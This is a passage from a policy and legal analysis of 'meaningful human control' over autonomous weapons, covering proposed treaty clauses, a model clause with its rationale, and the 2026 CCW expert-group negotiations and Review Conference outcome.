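The ICRC lists the kinds of limit it wants but gives no numbers. It suggests, for example, limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limiting use to places without civilians. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adds a limit on the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike, which is particularly useful because that time measures how old the commander's information is.

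Directive 3000.09 also requires testing and training to give the department enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get operator input. This rule would cover a munition that strays from its assigned road, but the directive doesn't limit the period or area a commander may choose, so she could still have a weapon search a whole province for a week.

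A treaty clause could set numerical limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and an inspector could check them with a map and a clock. The CCW has used numbers before. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.

No single limit on area or duration suits every environment. Article 36 noted that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land. Commanders may also treat a limit as permission. Under a 30-minute limit, a commander might let a weapon search a busy market for the full 30 minutes, even though five would be too long. Fixed limits therefore work best alongside a general duty to set tighter ones when the situation requires.

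Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 paper, suggest how a treaty could combine a strict rule with exceptions. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort.
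5. Software does everything after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and exceptions would depend on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works. Level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive system. For weapons aimed at people or occupied vehicles, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require at least level 3, even where no civilians are present, so that a person can check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. States might also have to tell one another which exceptions they use.

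The scheme would let negotiators argue about one missile defence system without reopening the main rule. But under the CCW's consensus procedure, any party could block an exception. Governments that needed the exception would then have a reason to stay out of the treaty.

### Two clauses and three weapons

The effects of these choices are easier to see with two invented clauses. An open clause, modelled on the central sentence of Directive 3000.09, might read:

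> States shall design autonomous weapon systems so that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

A strict clause might read:

> A person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon system throughout an attack. The weapon may search no more than 2 square kilometres for no more than 30 minutes, and may strike only once.

The loitering munition in the table searches a road for six hours with no communications link. The drone's pilot chooses a lorry, and after jamming cuts the link, software steers the drone the rest of the way.

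| Weapon | Open clause | Strict clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic gun firing at missiles | Allowed: the crew decides when to switch it on and can switch it off | Prohibited: it stays on for hours and may fire at several missiles |
| Loitering munition | Allowed, if its government considers choosing the road and the hours to be appropriate judgement | Prohibited: it searches for too long and nobody can stop it |
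| Drone that loses its link | Allowed: the pilot chose the lorry | Not covered if it can only follow that lorry; prohibited if it can choose another |

The open clause allows all three weapons. It would exclude only a weapon whose design left no room for human judgement. The full directive is stricter, because senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The loitering munition would normally need both approvals, but the ship's gun would not, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. Even the full directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to an official quoted in Breaking Defense (2023).

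The strict clause prohibits a ship's gun that hardly anyone wants to ban, yet it might not cover the drone. A good clause has to distinguish between three things the drone might do after its link fails. Suppose a school bus then stops beside the lorry. The pilot can no longer call off the strike, but neither can an artillery crew once a shell is in the air. If the drone hits three seconds later, the two cases are very similar. If it flies on alone for ten minutes, the pilot's decision is badly out of date. If the lorry disappears into a tunnel and the drone attacks the next one it detects, software has chosen the target.

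### Is the phrase too vague for law?

Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement for meaningful human control "little more than an empty box" in 2019, although they also thought its ambiguity might help bridge differences between governments. Vagueness is a serious defect in a rule that soldiers have to follow and courts may have to enforce, because a commander should be able to tell before an attack whether it would break the law.

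Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" can answer that the law of war already depends on open terms. Article 57 requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions, a term with no numerical threshold. Some of the CCW's protocols define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Armies still train officers to apply the rule.

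Comparing "meaningful" with "feasible" helps, but "feasible" qualifies a list of specific tasks, such as verifying that a target is military, warning civilians and choosing the method of attack that endangers them least. A commander who could easily have checked a building but did not has clearly broken the rule, wherever the outer limits of "feasible" lie. A bare duty to "maintain meaningful human control" does not specify any such tasks. Drafters can fix this by listing what the commander must know, decide and be able to do.

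The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a partial remedy in 2016. She argued that the existing principles of international humanitarian law should serve as a floor for interpreting "meaningful human control", so that no reading of the phrase could undermine them. This would stop a government from arguing that an attack was acceptable merely because a human controlled the weapon. It would also count against a reading so strict that it forced a commander to use a less accurate weapon and kill more civilians.

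Wood cites Crootof for the idea that existing law sets a minimum for meaningful human control, and for the related idea that meaningful human control is itself a minimum condition that states can add to. But existing law leaves some questions open, such as how many hours one attack may last, and a treaty would still have to answer them.

### Is it a ban under another name?

Some critics think the phrase "meaningful human control" is too strict. Wood argues that certain versions of the requirement are a "ban in disguise". If control means that a person must direct or watch every attack, then what looks like a condition for using weapons that operate alone after launch in fact prohibits all of them. Wood adds that this reading would also forbid many missile defences.

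This is a good objection to a rule about every strike, but Article 36, one of Wood's main targets, proposed a rule about the attack as a whole. Campaigners were also open about their intentions. The stated aim of the 2019 treaty elements was "effectively to ban" systems that amount to fully autonomous weapons or that people use as such.

Wood instead proposes establishing control before launch. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations, and so cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Because the weapon follows the rules she sets, Wood regards it as an extension of her will even when nobody is watching. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users would no longer have ultimate control over the program.

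Wood explains persuasively how a commander can control a weapon she cannot recall, but on his account control is very hard to lose. He thinks someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful human control over it and is merely using that control negligently. A treaty that required only this kind of control would prohibit almost nothing.

Wood also assumes that governments act in good faith, since no rule would restrain those that don't. But many governments fall between good faith and bad, and will obey a clear limit but interpret a loosely worded one in their own favor. Wood accepts that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, so he and the more moderate campaigners could probably agree on much of a clause that stated those limits as duties.

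Any useful requirement will prohibit some weapons or some uses of them. Drafters can respond to the charge that their clause is a disguised ban by publishing and defending a list of existing weapons it would prohibit.

### A model clause

The following clause tries to avoid the faults of both invented clauses:

> 1. Each State Party shall ensure that a responsible commander exercises meaningful human judgement and control over any attack in which software selects a target, whether or not a person approves the strike.
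> 2. Before the attack, the commander shall know what the weapon may mistake for a target and who is likely to be in the area, and shall record a reason for attacking that place at that time.
> 3. The commander shall limit the targets, area, duration and number of strikes so that this knowledge remains accurate until the last strike. No limit may exceed the ceilings in the Annex.
> 4. A weapon that loses contact with its operator may complete a strike on a target that a person has chosen, but shall not select another.
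> 5. No State Party shall use a weapon to select and attack persons without a human decision about each of them. A crewed military vehicle counts as an object.

| Phrase | Drafting choice | Moral reason it serves |
|---|---|---|
| "Whenever software selects a target, whether or not a person approves" | Keeps control out of the definition, so a government cannot escape the treaty by claiming control; also covers the operator who presses a button when a light comes on | Considered decision |
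| "shall ensure that a responsible commander exercises" | A positive duty about conduct, not only design | Responsibility |
| "meaningful human judgement and control" | An adjective that excludes nominal approval, with nouns for both thought and power | Considered decision |
| "what the weapon may mistake for a target and who is likely to be in the area" | An open standard tied to specific knowledge | Fewer civilian deaths |
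| "record a reason for attacking that place at that time" | A task that an inspector can check | Meaning; responsibility |
| "limit the targets, area, duration and number of strikes" | An open duty beneath fixed ceilings | Fewer civilian deaths |
| "shall not select another" | A prohibition that testers can check by cutting the link | Considered decision |
| "a human decision about each of them" | A prohibition on one kind of use | Dignity; respect for the enemy |

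The Annex would need separate ceilings for land, sea and air. It would also need lower ceilings for weapons that nobody can stop after launch, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid paragraph 4 by building a munition without a link to an operator. Supervised defence against incoming missiles would need a longer time limit to allow the ship's gun.

Under the clause, the commander could not let the loitering munition search an open road for six hours, because her knowledge would not stay accurate for that long. She could use it for a few minutes over a stretch she had just checked. The drone could finish its attack on the pilot's lorry but would have to break off if it lost sight of the lorry. The Annex should also limit how long the drone may fly on alone.

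Anyone who thinks the lorry driver's dignity matters as much as an infantryman's would have reason to delete the sentence about crewed vehicles from paragraph 5. Someone concerned only with civilian deaths might drop the whole paragraph if machines proved clearly better than soldiers at recognising civilians.

If negotiators have to give something up, they should start with the adjective "meaningful." Replacing it with "context-appropriate" in paragraph 1 would do little harm as long as paragraphs 2 to 4 remained. Without those paragraphs, keeping "meaningful" would not be enough to prevent the six-hour search.

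## What states agreed in 2026

Governments have agreed on much less than the model clause would require. On 5 September 2026, the GGE adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgement, but they are not binding. Turkey said just before the adoption that it saw no new legal standard in them. In November, the CCW's Review Conference gave the group two more years to turn the elements into an instrument.

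### The December 2025 draft

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows the elements before the last round of bargaining. (LAWS is the CCW's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

The draft describes these weapons as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets, or if a particular use kills nobody. The sensor-fused round, the ship's gun and the lorry munition all fit this description. It excludes targeting software such as Lavender and any system that cannot fire until an operator presses a button, however little the operator knows. The draft therefore does little about human approval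 that is only a formality.

It prohibits attacks on civilians and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, all of which the law already forbids. A more specific clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". The clause concerns effects, so the commander does not have to know which lorry the munition will hit. It also depends on circumstances, so it can permit a sensor-fused round over desert that is under observation and forbid the same round over a village that is not.

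The words "as required by IHL" keep the threshold set by existing law, and governments dispute where that threshold lies. In the earlier calculation, a munition that searched 100 square kilometres for six hours had a 55% chance of at least one false match. A commander could rely on the clause by claiming that she had anticipated this harm and judged it proportionate. A critic could rely on the same clause, answering that she did not know whose vehicle would be hit and could not limit the harm after launch.

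The draft then calls for context-appropriate human judgement and control, which "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Control is a means of obeying the law here and has no separate value. States "should ensure" it through five measures, among others:

- A: Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives "due regard" to ethical considerations.
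- B: Make sure that users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- C: Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during use.
- D: Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
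- E: Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures cover most of the kinds of limit that campaigners and the ICRC had requested, but they set no numerical limits. The lorry munition could satisfy all five. Its commander assessed the attack's legality before launch, chose the road and the hours, and gave the munition a fixed target profile for military lorries. It has no communications link, but a timer that destroys it after six hours would satisfy measure D.

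The general who sends forty munitions across a province for a week also comes close to passing, because the province is a defined perimeter, a week is a duration and forty is a number of engagements. The draft does not require a separate human judgement for each attack, so an objector would have to argue that he could not "adequately" anticipate the effects. Article 36 had feared from the start that one judgement might cover a whole campaign, and the measures do not rule this out.

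### From the July draft to the final report

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text (5 June), two drafts of the final report (7 July and 3 September) and the final report itself (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The July draft was in some ways stronger than December's. According to the ICRC's August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required the weapons' operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But it no longer included the restriction to military objects.

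The ICRC wanted to restore that restriction and tighten it, limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but may have returned to its ordinary route by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. A tank doesn't change in this way, so the commander's information about it stays accurate for longer.

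On 1 September Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, urged states to adopt the July text or a stronger one. Two days later the chair presented a shorter version. According to the UN's transcript, he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. The corresponding paragraph in the December draft told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

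States cut more of the text in the last day and a half. Human Rights Watch reported after the adoption that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Statements by the chair, Human Rights Watch and Turkey together show the main changes, but the official report is the source for exact wording.

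| Element | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation of the weapons | Weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention | Kept, with new wording on "specific" groups of targets |
| Ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Kept in July; the final report retains prohibitions based on IHL |
| Duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Included | Cut on 3 September |
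| Term for the human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Reordered as "control and human judgment"; the chair proposed a separate paragraph on context |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Included in measure A | Kept in July, cut in September |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included in measure B | Kept in July; absent from the chair's compromise wording in the last week, and several delegations asked for it back |
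| No significant change to the mission without a human | Included as measure C | Kept |
| Restriction to military objects | Included in measure E | Cut by July |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Added by July, cut in September |
| Application to design and development | Included | Cut in September |
| Law that the use of force must respect | International law, in particular IHL | Narrowed to "international law applicable in armed conflict" |

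Human Rights Watch's list of losses is mostly consistent with the drafts. The December text contains the reference to ethics, and Israel asked the group to delete the sentence that contained it. The four technical terms, however, do not appear in the December draft, so removing them undid an addition made in the past few months. On 3 September the chair was still defending a paragraph with terms that some delegations did not recognise as agreed IHL, and he had added explanations to make it acceptable. After the adoption he described only a requirement that people "can" understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons.

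That replacement is weaker, because a commander may understand that a weapon is unpredictable. A predictability requirement would bar her from using it, whereas a requirement that its effects can be understood might only require her to learn about the problem. The ban on uses whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit would still apply, but the July draft had also put a duty on the people who build and test the weapon.

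The final version probably narrowed the text less than Human Rights Watch reported. Human Rights Watch said the text had gone from covering all international law to covering only international humanitarian law (IHL), but the chair told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement must ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had explained during the session that similar wording would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. The change does exclude peacetime policing, which is one reason campaigners had wanted the broader reference.

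### Which weapons the final text covers

According to the UN's transcript, the chair put on record hours before the adoption that the group understood its characterisation to depend on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals to use a system's purpose or primary function instead. A loitering munition that can attack on its own is therefore covered, even if its maker sold it as a weapon that attacks only after approval.

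The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon still falls within the characterisation if it is given a category and decides which objects in that category to attack. The lorry munition is therefore covered, because "army lorries on this road" is a category. A missile that can only pursue a convoy an officer has picked out is presumably not covered.

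This is close to the distinction that survived the objections to Acheson and Moyes, between a person's reason for attacking a particular target and a machine's match with a profile. But it brings knowledge into the definition, which creates the loophole discussed earlier. A government might say that the text did not apply because its commander had identified the column before she fired a sensor-fused round at it. The best reply is the chair's emphasis on capability, since the same round could select between a tank and a tractor in a village. A future treaty would need to state that reply, because the chair's explanation only records what the group understood.

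### The dispute over control and human judgement

According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether complying with IHL always required human control when a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected anything. The question came up again at the last session, when the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer describes "control".

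The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the argument. It is an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software, so quotations from it may contain errors. Israel supported the new word order because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested someone must control the system continuously. The United Kingdom thought human mechanisms were only part of the controls that lawful use requires. Pakistan objected that people take every control measure, including setting the area, duration and target profile, and that the word "control" alone might suggest a machine could control itself. Norway, which called even the phrase "human judgment and control" a major concession, said it could accept the reversal if the rest of the package preserved the human role.

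Both sides have a point about the wording, because a boundary programmed into a munition restrains it when nobody is watching, but a person set that boundary. The reordering matters much less than the next sentence in the chair's proposal, which dealt with when people have to make their judgement.

Under that sentence, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use would comply with IHL. Suppose the lorry commander makes this determination at noon and learns at three o'clock that refugees have started using the road. She has already done what the sentence required. Norway feared that readers would think a decision before activation was enough, although Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians. Pakistan pointed out that the word "provided" could turn the determination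 into a substitute for control. A commander might be fully diligent and still be unable to stop the weapon.

Ireland, supported by Norway and Pakistan, wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement. Norway would have extended this to cases where changing circumstances require a new assessment. The commander has no link to her munition, so it would fail this standard as soon as the law required her to reconsider.

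Singapore objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully in the seconds available to an air-defence system. Norway answered that its wording did not demand constant control. It required that a person be able to apply a judgement at the point where the law requires one. This answer seems right for the ship's gun, because its crew can reconsider the situation between salvos and switch the gun off, without deciding about each missile.

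Israel wanted to drop the determination and require only that the use comply with IHL. In its view, the law prescribes the outcome and lets armed forces choose how to reach it. But some rules on attack govern conduct, such as the duty to verify targets in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. A commander can breach that duty even if the target turns out to be a lawful one, such as a tank. Israel can reply that it is not a party to the Protocol, although many states regard its main rules on precautions as customary law.

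The ICRC agreed that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but insisted that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. In its view, existing law already required this. The group adopted the new word order, and Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

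### Why governments disagreed about new law

Turkey gave the clearest legal reason for caution in its statement before the adoption. Like Israel and the United States, it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. If it agreed without comment that states "must" do something the protocol requires, others might later cite the report as evidence that the rule binds all states as customary law. Turkey therefore declared that each "must" reflects only the obligations a state already has, and that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing IHL. It also rejected the idea that the group's work should lead towards a binding instrument.

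The United States was largely content with the chair's structure of prohibitions and regulations. On 3 September it similarly said that the remaining task was to state legal principles accurately and mark clearly what was not law. It also wanted the text to recognise that commanders decide in good faith, on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

Russia gave broader reasons. Its delegation told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. Russia expects these weapons to reduce the harm of war in some respects. It accepts that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but would let each state decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control.

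The concern about customary law is legitimate and explains why these governments wanted careful verbs. It explains less well why some of them resisted the list of measures, because the December draft had already introduced the list with "should". Israel asked for the words "where appropriate" and regarded the measures as practical tools for particular circumstances. Canada also denied that they were cumulative obligations. Perhaps governments expected that others would judge their attacks by the list even if it contained only recommendations.

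The ICRC answered that the list was already a minimum. The measures set no maximum area or duration, and two of them required only that users *can* limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. Norway preferred the chair's introductory wording, which made the list neither mandatory nor optional. That wording was sensible diplomacy, but a court applying a treaty would have to decide whether the list was mandatory or optional.

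Austria thought it was dangerous to leave the matter to national interpretation, because dozens of governments might apply the same law in different ways. Under Russia's proposal to let each state choose its own forms of control, for example, one army could recall its munitions whenever a road filled with refugees while another let them continue, and both would be complying with the rule.

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which even the July draft did not include. In its August paper, the ICRC said it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It added that police might adopt them and armed groups might acquire them. These are mainly predictions about how the weapons would be used, so they could persuade a government that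 has no view on whether being killed by an algorithm offends human dignity.

### What the text obliges anyone to do

The report creates no new obligation. France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Portugal said that delegates were not codifying or developing international law. Armies must obey the elements that restate IHL, because IHL already binds them. The other elements are voluntary guidance for governments.

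The guidance could still be useful. A national weapons reviewer could ask how a new munition meets each measure, and a parliament could ask why its army had set no time limit. Most importantly, future negotiators will have a text to start from. But a binding protocol that copied the measures unchanged would achieve little. It would still need maximum limits on area and duration, a human judgement for every attack, and records that show whether the judgement took place.

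Little of the moral argument remains. The word "meaningful" does not appear in the December draft, and UNODA's programme for the last session lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The deleted reference to ethics was only a few words long and gave no guidance on what to do about an ethical objection after considering it. Its removal still matters because it was the only part of the five measures that required a commander to consider anything besides the law.

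Two other passages of the December draft come closer to what Acheson and Moyes wanted. One is a version of the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience. Greece had doubted that this appeal was enough to support a prohibition. The CCW's preamble already contains the clause, so a new protocol could rely on it in any case. The other passage is a statement that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The chair lists responsibility and accountability among the subjects of the final report, so this moral reason has fared best.

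Responsibility was also the easiest reason for governments to accept, since it forbids no particular weapon. The commander who launched the lorry munition can answer for the driver's death under either version of the text. Both require the target to be lawful, but neither requires her to have had a further reason for attacking that stretch of road at that hour. During the debate, Nigeria asked for language to exclude "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh wanted judgement to remain meaningful in the circumstances in which force is applied. Article 36 had added the word "meaningful" in 2013 because of almost the same concern.

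### The Review Conference and the October vote

By the time the group finished, 76 states supported starting treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted in August. Those 70 make up about 55% of the convention's 128 parties, but a majority is not enough for a decision under the consensus rule.

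The General Assembly can act by vote, and in October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution with the support of 163 states. The ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Many governments want talks, but not all 163 would necessarily accept a strict clause, because a state can vote for negotiations while hoping to exempt its own munitions.

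The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November but did not agree to start negotiations on a protocol. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC had also wanted negotiations in 2027.

Early on Saturday 21 November it settled on a two-year process instead. The GGE is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The new instrument could still end up as a political declaration.

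Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, warned that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

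The group will decide by consensus, so Turkey or Russia could block it from recommending a binding protocol. Supporters of a treaty could then turn to the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after three states blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Russia has called discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty made through the General Assembly might not include the governments most likely to use these weapons.
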